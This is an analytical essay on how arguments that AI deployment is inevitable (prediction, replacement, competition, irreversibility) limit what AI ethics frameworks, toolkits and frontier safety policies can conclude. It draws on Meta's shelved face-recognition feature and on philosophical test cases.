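# How claims that AI deployment is inevitable limit what AI ethics frameworks can conclude

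## What AI ethics frameworks decide, and where inevitability enters

An AI ethics framework is any document or procedure that an organisation uses to judge whether its AI work is acceptable. The term covers a one-page list of principles, a checklist for engineers, a formal assessment of a system's effects on the public, and the safety policy of a company that trains the largest models. People use these frameworks to decide how a product should be deployed or whether it should be deployed at all. A framework that works well for the first question may offer no way to answer the second.

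In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition, known internally as "Name Tag", to the camera-equipped glasses it sells under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. According to Road to VR's *Meta’s Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses*, the company was considering at least two versions. One would recognise people the wearer is already connected to on a Meta platform. The other would also identify strangers who have a public account on a site such as Instagram. The first version exposes fewer people, and Meta could add an opt-out to either. A careful reviewer might well recommend the first version with an opt-out, which would be a sensible answer to the question of how to deploy Name Tag.

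The ACLU (2026), the American civil liberties organisation, took up the other question. With 74 other groups it wrote to Meta's chief executive in April and asked him not to release face recognition on any Meta wearable. The signatories argued that no design change or opt-out could resolve their concerns, because the harm falls on passers-by, and there is no way to get meaningful consent from everyone a wearer walks past. If they are right, the reviewer has found the best way of doing something Meta should not do. If they are wrong, the reviewer's advice may stand. Either way, nobody can settle the disagreement by improving the opt-out. (The signatories did hedge a little. They also asked Meta to consult affected communities before any decision to put biometric identification into consumer devices, a request that matters only if the flat refusal fails.)

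### The kinds of framework

Statements of principle are the loosest kind of AI ethics framework. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 of them, 88% from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; the rest came from universities, intergovernmental bodies, professional societies and others, including one federation of trade unions. Transparency appeared in 73 documents and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84. More than a quarter of the documents addressed the issuer's own members, employees or immediate circle. A team can apply a principle like transparency to almost any system, which helps explain why so many organisations could agree on it, and also why it is hard to see how it could rule out a system on its own. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) still records critics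 calling many such guidelines "toothless" because they lack a concrete mechanism for implementation.

Toolkits try to supply the mechanism. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined 27 of them, including open-source code, worksheets, checklists and decks of cards. Most were for developers, data scientists and designers, and technology companies helped create 16 of them. Toolkits are voluntary, so they have an effect only if a team chooses to use them, and *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) cites studies in which industry practitioners rarely did.

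Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Situate AI Guidebook* that most toolkits also assume someone has already decided to develop the system, so the improvements they prompt tend to leave the underlying technology unchanged. Their guidebook, written with 32 people from American public agencies and community groups, instead offers 132 questions for deciding "whether and under what conditions" an agency should go ahead with a proposed AI tool.

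An impact assessment is done for one particular system. Under a definition that Kawakami and colleagues borrow, the assessors document the undertaking, evaluate the effects it might have, and assign responsibility for those effects. Both companies and public bodies write them, and *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025) lists Microsoft's impact assessment template alongside the European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), from the American research institute Data & Society, is for organisations without large technical teams. It recommends talking to the people a system is most likely to affect, ideally while the project is still an idea, so that the team can "reimagine a project" or mitigate its failures before deployment. Reimagining allows larger changes than mitigation, but whether it can include dropping the project will depend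 on who takes part. Assessments vary in force more than toolkits do. Some are voluntary guides, but *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) notes that new regulation has begun to include impact assessments for high-risk systems. Some organisations carry them out at the design stage and others only once the system is running, when it is too late to decide whether to build it.

Frontier safety frameworks are the newest kind, and the only kind that includes stopping as a standard component. In each one, a company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for in its most advanced models and what it will do if a model has them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced one by late 2025, more than half of them that year.

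*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a safety framework should work. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then sets a threshold for a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons, and a matching threshold for how well its safeguards work. If a model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must reach the second. If they cannot, the company should pause development or deployment until they can.

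The published policies are vaguer than this. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from established risk management; the best reached 34% and the median was 18%. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for a step as large as a pause, and readers often cannot tell who has the final decision or a veto. Many of the commitments are voluntary, though laws have begun to cover them. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

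### Five places where the assumption can sit

An AI ethics framework of any kind has up to five parts, and the assumption that the system will be deployed can enter at any of them.

1. Scope is the range of questions that reviewers may raise, and the moment at which they start. If they start after a manager has approved the product, they inherit the approval as a fact.

2. The baseline is the situation with which reviewers compare deployment. If they compare it with a world where someone else has already released much the same thing, they count only the difference. In 2024, for instance, Harvard students paired Ray-Ban glasses with a commercial face recognition tool and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Name Tag adds less to a world with that trick in it than to a world without it. (The coalition cites the same episode and draws the opposite lesson, that a version from Meta itself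 would be a far bigger threat.)

3. The list of harms is the set of damages that reviewers look for. If it holds only faults that a developer could repair, such as a higher error rate on Black faces, then reviewers have nowhere to enter the damage that a perfectly accurate system would do, like the end of anonymity in the street.

4. The right to refuse settles who can say no, and with what effect. Where affected people may comment and staff may raise concerns, but only the executives who want the product can halt it, a refusal becomes one more piece of feedback.

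5. Stopping conditions are the circumstances in which the organisation has committed itself to hold back, pause or withdraw. If it has written none, or has left them all to its own discretion, deployment is what happens by default.

A framework can be sound in one of these parts while another leaves little or no room to decide against deployment. For example, a company might write strict stopping conditions but measure them from a baseline so generous that they almost never apply. The extreme case is a deployment-assuming framework, in which every possible result is some way of deploying.

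A framework can assume deployment without treating it as inevitable. People who argue that deployment is inevitable claim that the technology will arrive whatever a given actor does, so the only choice is how it arrives. Many reviewers have never made or heard that argument and assume deployment because another department has already decided on it. The two cases can look identical on paper, but they call for different remedies. Holding the review earlier can fix the problem when the decision has already been made, but it will do little when reviewers believe that refusing changes nothing.

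### Not building, stopping and holding back

Chappidi and Singh define *non-development* as an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, and *abandonment* as its decision to stop building or using one. Abandonment can therefore come at almost any point, from the first collection of data to years after release. Kawakami and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using its fraud detection system, MiDAS, only after more than two years, when it realised that the system had falsely flagged over 90% of its cases. Chappidi and Singh use "abandonment" neutrally. An organisation that abandons a system may spare the public something that never worked, or it may lose something useful because the money ran out.

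*Non-deployment* means that a system is not in use, whether because nobody built it, its makers held it back, or they withdrew it. A general term is necessary because some real cases, such as Name Tag, do not fit the narrower terms.

In June 2026 the magazine WIRED reported finding code for the feature in the companion app for Meta's glasses, an app people had downloaded millions of times. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was still only exploring the technology (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). But Meta had added core components to the app as early as January, so when the coalition wrote in April, it was already too late to prevent the development of at least part of the system. Meta removed the code within days of WIRED's report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its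 smart glasses app*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had signed the letter, celebrated the removal in *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026).

Meta did not deploy Name Tag, but it may not have abandoned the feature. Removing the code from a public app does not establish that Meta stopped building it, and the removal falls well short of the long-term commitment the coalition had asked for.

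### The level at which someone refuses

Refusals also vary in scope, from a single feature to a product, a model, or a whole technology. The coalition opposed one feature across every wearable Meta makes. It did not ask Meta to stop selling the glasses, of which the company and its partner EssilorLuxottica reportedly sold more than seven million in 2025. Meta had refused face recognition before, when it shut down Facebook's system in 2021 and cited "growing societal concerns". That decision covered only one product, so Meta could still use the technology in later ones.

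Narrow refusals like this are common enough that Chappidi and Singh had to screen them out when they gathered cases of abandonment. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm but kept the algorithm. Uber suspended its self-driving vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued in Pittsburgh.

Frontier safety frameworks mostly govern individual models. A company that follows one faithfully may hold a model back at real cost and still assume it will train a more capable one. Even the strict version of the rule that Stelling and colleagues recommend is a pause only until the safeguards are good enough. Such a rule can rule out a particular model on a particular date, but for the company's work as a whole it is closer to a condition on timing.

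Non-deployment is a live option if the people using a framework could actually reach that result and act on it. Whether they could depends, therefore, on what they would be declining to deploy. A company can truthfully reply that its policy allows it to refuse a model, and a critic can truthfully complain that the same policy takes the building of such models for granted. They will misunderstand each other until one of them specifies whether they mean a particular model or such models in general.

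It is sometimes reasonable to take something as given. A team reviewing one feature of a pair of glasses cannot reconsider whether face recognition should exist, and if every review had to do so, none would finish. The problem arises when no one at any level considers that question. The feature team takes the product as given, the product team takes the company's strategy as given, and the company's leaders take the technology as given because they expect their rivals to build it anyway.

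## The arguments that deployment is inevitable

When company leaders say that a technology is inevitable, they may mean any of four things: that it will arrive, that a worse company will take their place if they hold back, that a company which abstains will lose its market and therefore its influence over what happens next, or that adoption has already gone too far to undo. These arguments depend on different facts, so evidence against one may not weaken the others, and a speaker who is losing one argument can switch to another without seeming to change the subject.

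### Prediction, replacement, survival and irreversibility

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2015, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted that the internet would "disappear", because people would wear and live among so many connected devices that they would stop noticing it. "It will be part of your presence all the time," he said, but he did not say who would decide to put the devices there. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2019) quotes this remark at the start of a chapter on the spread of sensors into ordinary life.

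Even if he was right, his prediction doesn't establish what Google should do. A criminologist can predict next year's burglaries quite accurately without giving anyone a reason to commit one. A prediction needs a further premise to support a conclusion about how someone should act, and each of the other three arguments includes one.

Anthropic's account of itself assumes that other developers would take its place if it stepped back. The company trains some of the most capable AI models while believing that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith deny that the company is contradicting itself and call its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they write, it is better to have safety-focused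 developers at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". They state the prediction as a condition and do not argue for it there, referring the reader to an older statement of the company's views. The bet's appeal depends on the comparison between Anthropic and the developers that would replace it.

Anthropic also gives a commercial reason. Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, "which, in turn, is central to our mission", because success lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. A company could give this reason even if all its rivals were as careful as it is. But nearly every launch brings in some revenue, so the argument supports nearly every launch. Unless a company specifies how much influence it needs and what it intends to do with it, there is no point at which it has earned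 enough to start turning down launches.

The best-known statement of the irreversibility argument is older than the current AI industry. In January 1999 Scott McNealy, the chief executive of Sun Microsystems, told reporters that consumers had "zero privacy anyway" and should "get over it". He was describing a loss of privacy that he thought had already happened rather than forecasting one.

Claims that AI deployment is inevitable are sometimes true. Nobody can take back an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it. But a company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, and the spread of one product doesn't settle whether to release the next. For example, millions of people unlock their phones with their faces, but Meta could still decide never to let its glasses identify strangers.

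Historians of technology use the term "technological momentum" for the way sunk costs make it harder to change course. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave the example of American cities in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Once a city has spread out for cars, it is hard to give it a dense centre for pedestrians. Dafoe suspects that people overstate such effects, since the path a society took was often the cheaper one anyway. He still advises asking, before a large investment, whether it will make a different path harder to choose later. His advice supports early review. McNealy's remark is an example of what people say when the review comes late.

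### From a forecast to a limit on duty

Of the four, the replacement argument matters most to AI ethics, because it makes refusing look like the careless option. It goes like this:

1. If company A does not deploy a system, company B will deploy one much like it.
2. B's system would do at least as much harm as A's.
3. So A would not reduce the harm by refusing. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. A company has a duty to refuse only if refusing would reduce the harm.
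5. So A has no duty to refuse.

In a stronger version of the argument, A has a duty to deploy if B's system would do more harm than A's and companies ought to do whatever leads to the least harm. Anthropic's bet that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier is close to this version.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical and could be false. B might arrive two years later, reach fewer people, or be building only because A is. (How much a reviewer should subtract for what B would have done is a question about baselines.) Premise 4 is a moral claim, and it is easy to leave unsaid because a shorter argument for the same conclusion seems not to need it.

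The shorter argument relies on the principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant, which means that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. On this argument, no single company can stop face recognition from spreading, so no single company has a duty to stop it. A company then only has to decide how to deploy it well, and its ethics framework need not raise any other question. The forecast that face recognition will spread therefore limits what a reviewer may conclude.

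The last step is a mistake. Meta cannot prevent every other company from selling glasses that identify strangers, but it can decline to sell them itself. The principle that "ought implies can" therefore rules out a duty to prevent the technology, but not a duty to abstain from it. Ruling out the duty to abstain also requires assuming that abstaining is pointless unless it prevents something, which is premise 4 again. Most people don't believe this in daily life. For example, someone may refuse to buy a stolen bicycle while knowing that the thief will find another buyer.

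Whether an actor "can" halt a technology also depends on who the actor is. Each of five companies may truthfully say that it cannot do so alone, even though the five could together, or a legislature could do it for them. This is a collective action problem, because all would be better off if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. If every company applies "ought implies can" only to itself, no company's framework will include the duty that the group could have carried out. A company could avoid this omission by including what it can do, such as backing a law that binds everyone or stating the terms on which it would stop if others did.

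### Three philosophical test cases

Philosophers have challenged premise 4 since at least 1973, when Bernard Williams published *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. Williams imagined George, who has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to someone without scruples who would pursue the research more zealously. Under premise 4, George has no duty to refuse, and under the stronger version he ought to take the job.

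Williams objected most to how *obvious* this answer becomes once only outcomes count. George's opposition to the weapons becomes one more feeling to weigh, and George becomes as responsible for what the zealous man would do as for what he does himself. Williams held instead that each person is specially responsible for his or her own acts. A defender of the older chemist can reply that George is putting his own clear conscience above the lives of whoever the extra weapons kill. Williams did not think his point settled every case. In a companion story, a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought he probably should.

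It is doubtful that much of this applies to a company. George's integrity consists in living by the commitments he has built his life around, and a corporation has no such life, though its employees do. The point about responsibility applies better. If a company releases a harmful system, the people it harms have a complaint against that company, and the fact that a rival would have done the same does not answer it. Askell and Carlsmith seem to agree, since they describe the competition and time pressure Anthropic works under but still accept "full responsibility for our actions regardless".

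Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to counting consequences, and he showed that careful counting defeats a careless argument related to the replacement argument. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to have lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch, so each has plainly harmed somebody. The next week, troubled by what they did, the bandits return and each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit leaves believing that he has hurt no one, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover's solution was to count each person's share of a harm, even when that share is too small for anyone to notice.

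The bandits' excuse that their part is too small to matter is easy to confuse with the claim that someone else would do exactly the same in their place. A company that adds one more tracking product to the thousands already in use is like a bandit who takes one bean from each bowl, and under Glover's rule it is responsible for its share of the harm. The rule doesn't help when a substitute would take the whole share of a bandit who stayed home. The total harm is then the same either way, so a consequentialist has to look at the side effects of refusing, such as whether it makes the next refusal easier. Those side effects ought to be larger for a company than for George, because if one of five leading developers withdrew a product on ethical grounds, the other four would at least have to explain why they had not done the same.

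George's colleague treats the zealous chemist's conduct as a fact to plan around. In "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter asked whether people may treat their *own* future conduct that way. In their example, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for it and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, even though nothing would prevent him from doing so, and that would be worse than letting someone else do it.

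Jackson and Pargetter concluded that the professor ought to decline. Their view, actualism, is that an option should be judged by what the agent would actually do after choosing it. Possibilists say that he ought to accept, since he is able to accept and write, and that laziness shouldn't release anyone from a duty. Actualists reasonably reply that the professor is still at fault, because he ought to both accept and write, and he is not going to.

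A company that joins a race on the promise of being the careful competitor is in much the same position as the professor. It can join and then hold back a dangerous model. But if it would in fact release the model once its investors, staff and customers depended on the revenue, then by actualist reasoning the promise is no reason to join. Companies that argue from hard-headed forecasts about their rivals should therefore be equally hard-headed in forecasting their own behaviour, and the obvious evidence is whether a company has kept or loosened its own safety policy under pressure. The possibilists' worry applies to companies too, because a chief executive who says "our shareholders would never let us stop" may be describing the company's own unwillingness as an external constraint.

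### Inevitability as a justification

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society adapts to it. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of digital cultures, observed that academics had been refuting this view for decades while people outside academia kept using it. In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), she distinguished several kinds of determinism. Descriptive determinism is a claim about how technical and social change have happened, which historians can test. People use justificatory determinism to defend decisions, as when an employer cites new machinery as the reason for redundancies. This justification may remain just as useful to the employer even after historians have refuted the descriptive claim.

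Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, found that leaders of high-tech organisations chose a course for their company, then told the public that technology had made it inevitable, and so avoided taking responsibility for the choice. "Discursive closure" means that discussion ends early, because there is little point in debating something that nobody appears to have decided.

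Shoshana Zuboff, a Harvard Business School professor, calls the general attitude "inevitabilism". Her clearest example dates from 2009, when the public learned that Google kept people's search histories indefinitely. Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, said the reality was that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff (2019) replies in *What Is Surveillance Capitalism?* that companies retain the information, not search engines. Google had treated the same records as waste in its early years, and kept them later because they had become valuable for selling advertisements. Schmidt presented that business decision as a property of search engines.

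Zuboff goes further and says that people use this language on purpose. Smith School of Business' *Don't Buy What Surveillance Capitalism Is Selling* reports a lecture in which she called inevitability rhetoric "designed to render us helpless and passive". That intent is hard to establish from quotations, and many engineers who talk this way surely believe it. But her argument doesn't need the intent, because a sincere claim that nobody has a choice ends a discussion just as early as a cynical one.

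She also thinks the habit affects the proposed remedies. She writes in the book that better encryption, better anonymisation and data ownership "only acknowledge the inevitability of commercial surveillance". This is very nearly the complaint against frameworks that assume deployment, but she overstates it, since a person can encrypt her messages and also campaign for a ban.

Zuboff does, however, think that competition constrains the companies. She writes of the move to put sensors everywhere that, for these firms, "this transition is not a choice", because they compete to predict behaviour and better predictions need more data. She thinks people can change the rules under which the firms compete, and can even outlaw the business model altogether. So she agrees with the chief executive who says that his company would suffer by abstaining alone, but she does not think this makes deployment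 inevitable.

### Competition as a real constraint

Dafoe has spent longer than most studying when claims of inevitability like the chief executive's are right. As a doctoral student he wanted to explain long trends, such as why later societies so reliably have more powerful tools than earlier ones, but the scholars around him told him that nobody serious believed in determinism. He came to think that determinists and their critics were looking at different scales. Researchers who study a few people over a few years see choices and accidents, while those who study centuries see patterns that no one seems to have chosen.

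Dafoe's proposed mechanism, which he first published in 2015 and repeated in the interview with 80,000 Hours, is competition. Defenders of human choice say that technology forces nobody and "merely opens the door". Dafoe accepts this but adds that military and economic rivals then force everyone to adopt it. A group can ignore a new technology until another group gains enough of an advantage from it. The first group must then adopt the technology or lose its resources to the second.

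His main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. (Historians have objected that Japan never lost its firearms entirely, but Dafoe's argument requires only that it fell far behind.) In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated its cannon, and demanded trade. Within about fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and a new government set out to learn as much as it could from Western industry.

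Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, looked for the same pressure in a much larger body of evidence, states' adoption of technology over about two centuries. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more rivals, which is consistent with the idea that governments adopt them to avoid attack or coercion. The finding also means that the pace of adoption depends on politics, which doesn't quite fit the claim that a technology is coming regardless.

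Dafoe's theory gives less support than it might seem to a company that says it has no choice. Even in his chosen example, the abstainers held out for two centuries, helped by being on an island. The pressure is also specific to technologies that give their users a decisive advantage. A government might well fear for its security if a rival had far better AI for cyber operations, but it is hard to name an equivalent fear about glasses that recognise strangers. Dafoe's own point about scale also counts against using his theory in a product review, because he finds the most room for choice in cases like these, which concern one company and one system over a few years.

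His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the related objection that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it can hardly be choosing its technologies for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but said that much of its effect comes from people anticipating what a rival would do to them and acting before it happens, much as an engineer tests a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane. This is plausible, and it means the constraint depends partly on people's beliefs about their rivals, which may be wrong.

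### Forecasts that help to bring themselves about

A forecast about technology, unlike an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, can help bring about what it predicts. When the head of a large technology company predicts that sensors will fill every room, investors look for sensor companies to fund, rivals start their own projects so as not to be late, and engineers train for the jobs they expect. Legislators begin drafting rules for managing the sensors because a ban now looks unrealistic, and people who dislike the idea conclude that objecting is a waste of time. Each of these reactions makes the forecast more likely to come true, and if it does, the executive will appear to have foreseen an outcome that the forecast helped cause.

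The feedback loop is strongest between rivals. Suppose company A builds a system only because it expects B to, and B builds one only because it expects A to. Premise 1 of the replacement argument is then true for both, and each can show its board evidence that the other is going ahead. Yet neither would be building if each had expected the other not to. A bank run works the same way, since each depositor withdraws money because they correctly expect the others to.

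Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. They examine the claim, popular among technology leaders, that AGI is possible "if not inevitable" and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. Drawing on earlier research which found that an innovation needs a shared way of talking about it before it can spread, they argue that whoever controls the talk gains indirect power over what other people do. They give the example of the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who in 2023 seemed to adopt AI companies' account of the technology after meeting their leaders. That October, before his AI summit, 122 organisations signed an open letter to him objecting to the industry's dominance of the debate.

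This is reasonable evidence that companies influenced what a government worried about, but not that talk caused anyone to build a particular system, which Westerstrand and colleagues do not try to trace. They also doubt that AGI is possible, on grounds from the philosophy of mind that many people reject, but the point about talk doesn't depend on that. A forecast of powerful AI does not always favour deployment. One of their own examples is the open letter of March 2023, in which AI researchers and business leaders called for a pause in training the largest models. Such a forecast helps deployment when it is combined with the claim that nobody could act on the warning.

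Critics of the industry can also imply that AI deployment is inevitable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a video lecture from October 2025 in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. Sanders never mentions technological determinism, but if a speaker presents AI as a force already out of control, the audience can choose only the guardrails.

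Dafoe has heard the complaint that talking about AGI as if it were bound to arrive takes away people's power to imagine something else. He replied that a naive picture of what is possible doesn't help reformers, because they will put their effort where the system resists change most. He has a point, but forecasters can respect it and keep the discussion open by stating what their forecasts depend on. "These systems will arrive within three years if the leading developers keep investing at this rate" is as realistic as "these systems are coming", and listeners can also tell from it whose decisions would have to change.

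### The case for taking part

None of this shows that a company is wrong to take part. The defence is that one company changes little by staying out but can change a good deal by taking part, and both claims have some merit.

For the first, Dafoe points to how AI itself developed. Researchers had the basic ideas for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could try them, so someone was very likely to make the breakthrough around then. If much of AI develops this way, a single laboratory that withdraws will mostly change when a breakthrough happens, perhaps only slightly.

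For the second point, Dafoe can offer his own career. He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI and was already advising DeepMind's founders informally. He left to join the company because he thought he would be more useful where he could see the decisions up close. In a crisis, he argues, a great deal depends on who is present and what ideas they bring. His team's work at DeepMind led to a concrete result, Google's frontier safety framework. Someone in that position may do enough by changing the order in which technologies arrive, without changing whether they arrive. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have had ready before the car.

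He is describing a company that employs him, and outsiders can't easily check his high opinion of its leaders. His evidence also shows that people can have influence outside AI companies. Jade Leung, who had worked closely with him at the Centre, later left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI safety institute. Founding a new frontier developer, however careful, also differs from joining an existing one such as DeepMind as an adviser, because it adds a competitor that every other developer can cite as a reason not to slow down.

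The two claims are also in some tension, because a company large enough to shift an industry's norms by taking part is probably large enough for its refusal to matter. A defender can reply that the company has power over how the technology arrives but not over whether it does. That position is coherent and may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Evidence that insiders improved a safety policy doesn't show that the company has no power over whether the technology arrives.

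Askell and Carlsmith write that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that Anthropic has bet that it is better to participate than to abstain in the civilization that exists. This comes close to saying that developers would need to coordinate in order to hold back. If so, a participant can also work to bring about that coordination. They expect commercial success to bring influence over policy, among other things, so it is fair to judge the bet partly by whether Anthropic uses that influence to make it possible for every developer, itself included, to hold back.

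## How ethics documents leave out the question of whether to build

People who draft AI ethics documents rarely argue that deployment is inevitable. Most skip the question of whether to build a system and discuss how to build it. Because they leave the assumption unstated, researchers have had to study it by looking at what the drafters discuss at length and what they omit.

### Seven public statements

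*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019), an early study of this kind that later critics still build on, examines seven prominent statements of AI values dating from December 2015 to May 2018. Industry was behind several of them. The Partnership on AI was a joint body of Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory with corporate sponsors. Axon, which sells weapons and body cameras to American police, had just announced an ethics board that could not veto its plans. Former technology insiders had founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against addictive design. Academics wrote most of the Montreal Declaration, human rights groups such as Amnesty International drafted the Toronto Declaration, and the last statement came from FATML, a series of research meetings on fairness in machine learning.

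Greene and colleagues used frame analysis, which studies how a text makes certain problems and solutions look like common sense while obscuring others. They worked inductively, without a fixed list of categories. The lead author tagged passages and let the tags develop, so that a mention of academic credentials became "expertise", which later split into technical and legal expertise. The two co-authors reviewed the themes and sent some passages back for another look. Four of the seven resulting themes concern who takes part and how. The drafters treat AI as a universal concern with objectively measurable harms, put experts in charge, consult widely to gain legitimacy, and want systems whose workings people can understand. The other three themes bear directly on whether to build.

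Greene and colleagues use the term "values-driven determinism" for the way the drafters describe AI both as a force to which society must adapt and as something that people make and are responsible for. The Partnership wrote that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market. The Montreal drafters asked what kinds of discrimination AI could create, as if it acted by itself, and then whether its developers should try to reduce inequality, as if they could control its effects. Greene and colleagues suggest that the drafters reconcile the two ideas by leaving control to experts, so that designers make the choices and everyone else prepares for the results. Greene and colleagues also noticed that the drafters present doing something new as a duty, but *not* doing something as a suggestion, if they mention it at all.

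Another theme is "design as locus of ethical scrutiny", meaning that drafters examine engineers' decisions but not managers'. The Center for Humane Technology attacked the business model of making money by capturing people's attention, yet its proposals were largely design changes, many of which companies had already adopted. Google, for example, put "digital wellness" tools into Android, which the Center could fairly count as a success. Launching a product is usually a business decision, so an ethics framework that covers only design will not cover the launch.

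If business decisions are not open to question, the only ethical course left is "better building". Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told the Washington Post that it would be "both naive and counterproductive" to say that the police shouldn't have the new technologies. The Montreal drafters did ask whether an autonomous agent should be allowed to kill an animal, but the principles they then proposed were about the good that AI should do. Greene and colleagues also describe Microsoft's work in 2018 to make face recognition more accurate on darker skin. Greater accuracy cannot resolve the question that the technologist and organiser Nabil Hassein had raised a year earlier about whose interests it would serve to identify Black people reliably.

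The clearest exception is in the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, which says that companies "should consider not deploying a machine learning application" if the risk of discrimination or another rights violation is too high or impossible to mitigate. This is very mild, since a company that has found a risk it cannot reduce still only has to think about stopping. But the Declaration also says that government measures "should be binding", so its drafters may have expected the law to prevent such deployments.

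Greene and colleagues conclude that no statement offers "not building" as an alternative. This is a little too strong, given their own evidence. Besides the Toronto clause, the Partnership's members promised to oppose technologies that would violate international conventions or human rights, which would rule out some systems entirely. So two of the seven statements could lead to a refusal to build, though both are worded so loosely that it would be hard to show a company had broken its promise.

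Seven statements chosen for their prominence cannot show how common the omission was. Google published its AI principles just after the sample ended, and they listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google dropped that list in 2025. Another team might also have sorted the same passages into different themes. The finding that the statements leave out the option of not building is more reliable than the other findings, because anyone can check it by reading the seven short documents.

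It is harder to say why the clause is missing. Greene and colleagues had no access to the decisions about whom to invite, and they acknowledge that they are speculating when they suggest these bodies kept their sharpest critics out. The omission also doesn't show what readers came to believe. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a close reading of two corporate essays on AGI, acknowledges that its method covers only how the essays work as writing and leaves open whether their audiences are persuaded or resist.

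### Toolkits and tools

Since values statements are short, their drafters might reasonably leave the question of whether to build for more detailed documents, such as toolkits. In 2021, Wong and colleagues found 57 candidate toolkits through research papers and the kind of web search a practitioner might run. They dropped 30, including several that hardly anyone seemed to use. Each author then read a third of the remaining 27 and collected passages on four questions, including what work a toolkit requires and what its makers say about the organisation where people will use it.

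Wong and colleagues did not record whether a team could use each toolkit to conclude that its system shouldn't exist, so their study gives no count of toolkits that leave the question out, only indirect evidence. Eleven of the 27 toolkits are open-source code, and much of that code measures the behaviour of a model that must already exist. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify checks for bias at each stage of a system's life, but its list of stages starts with data collection. Wong and colleagues found that toolkit makers generally propose an extra activity or discussion that fits into the existing development process, and leave the company's business model as it is. One guide, from the company integrate.ai, has executives "arbitrate stalemates" between technical, business and ethical aims.

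A few toolkits give people a way to object. The design firm IDEO encourages every team member to raise a "Pause flag" when a concept doesn't feel human-centred, but the flag could stop a project only if the person's manager allowed it. Just one of the 27 toolkits had resources for workers who want to organise and gain some power of their own. Another, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, gives community groups questions to put to officials and vendors. Wong and colleagues warn that their sample leans towards industry and may have missed tools from nonprofits and governments. They also say they are not asking anyone to abandon toolkits.

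Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide a much larger test in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. They narrowed 1,313 papers down to 226 tools and recorded which of nine stages of an AI project each tool addresses. The first stage, "value proposition", includes working out whether adding AI brings a net benefit over the status quo. Of the 82 tools that someone had validated in any way, even with a hypothetical case study, about 14 (17.1%) addressed this stage, while about 49 (59.8%) addressed statistical modelling. Two of the authors independently labelled a subset of the tools and mostly agreed, so the gap is unlikely to be one reader's impression.

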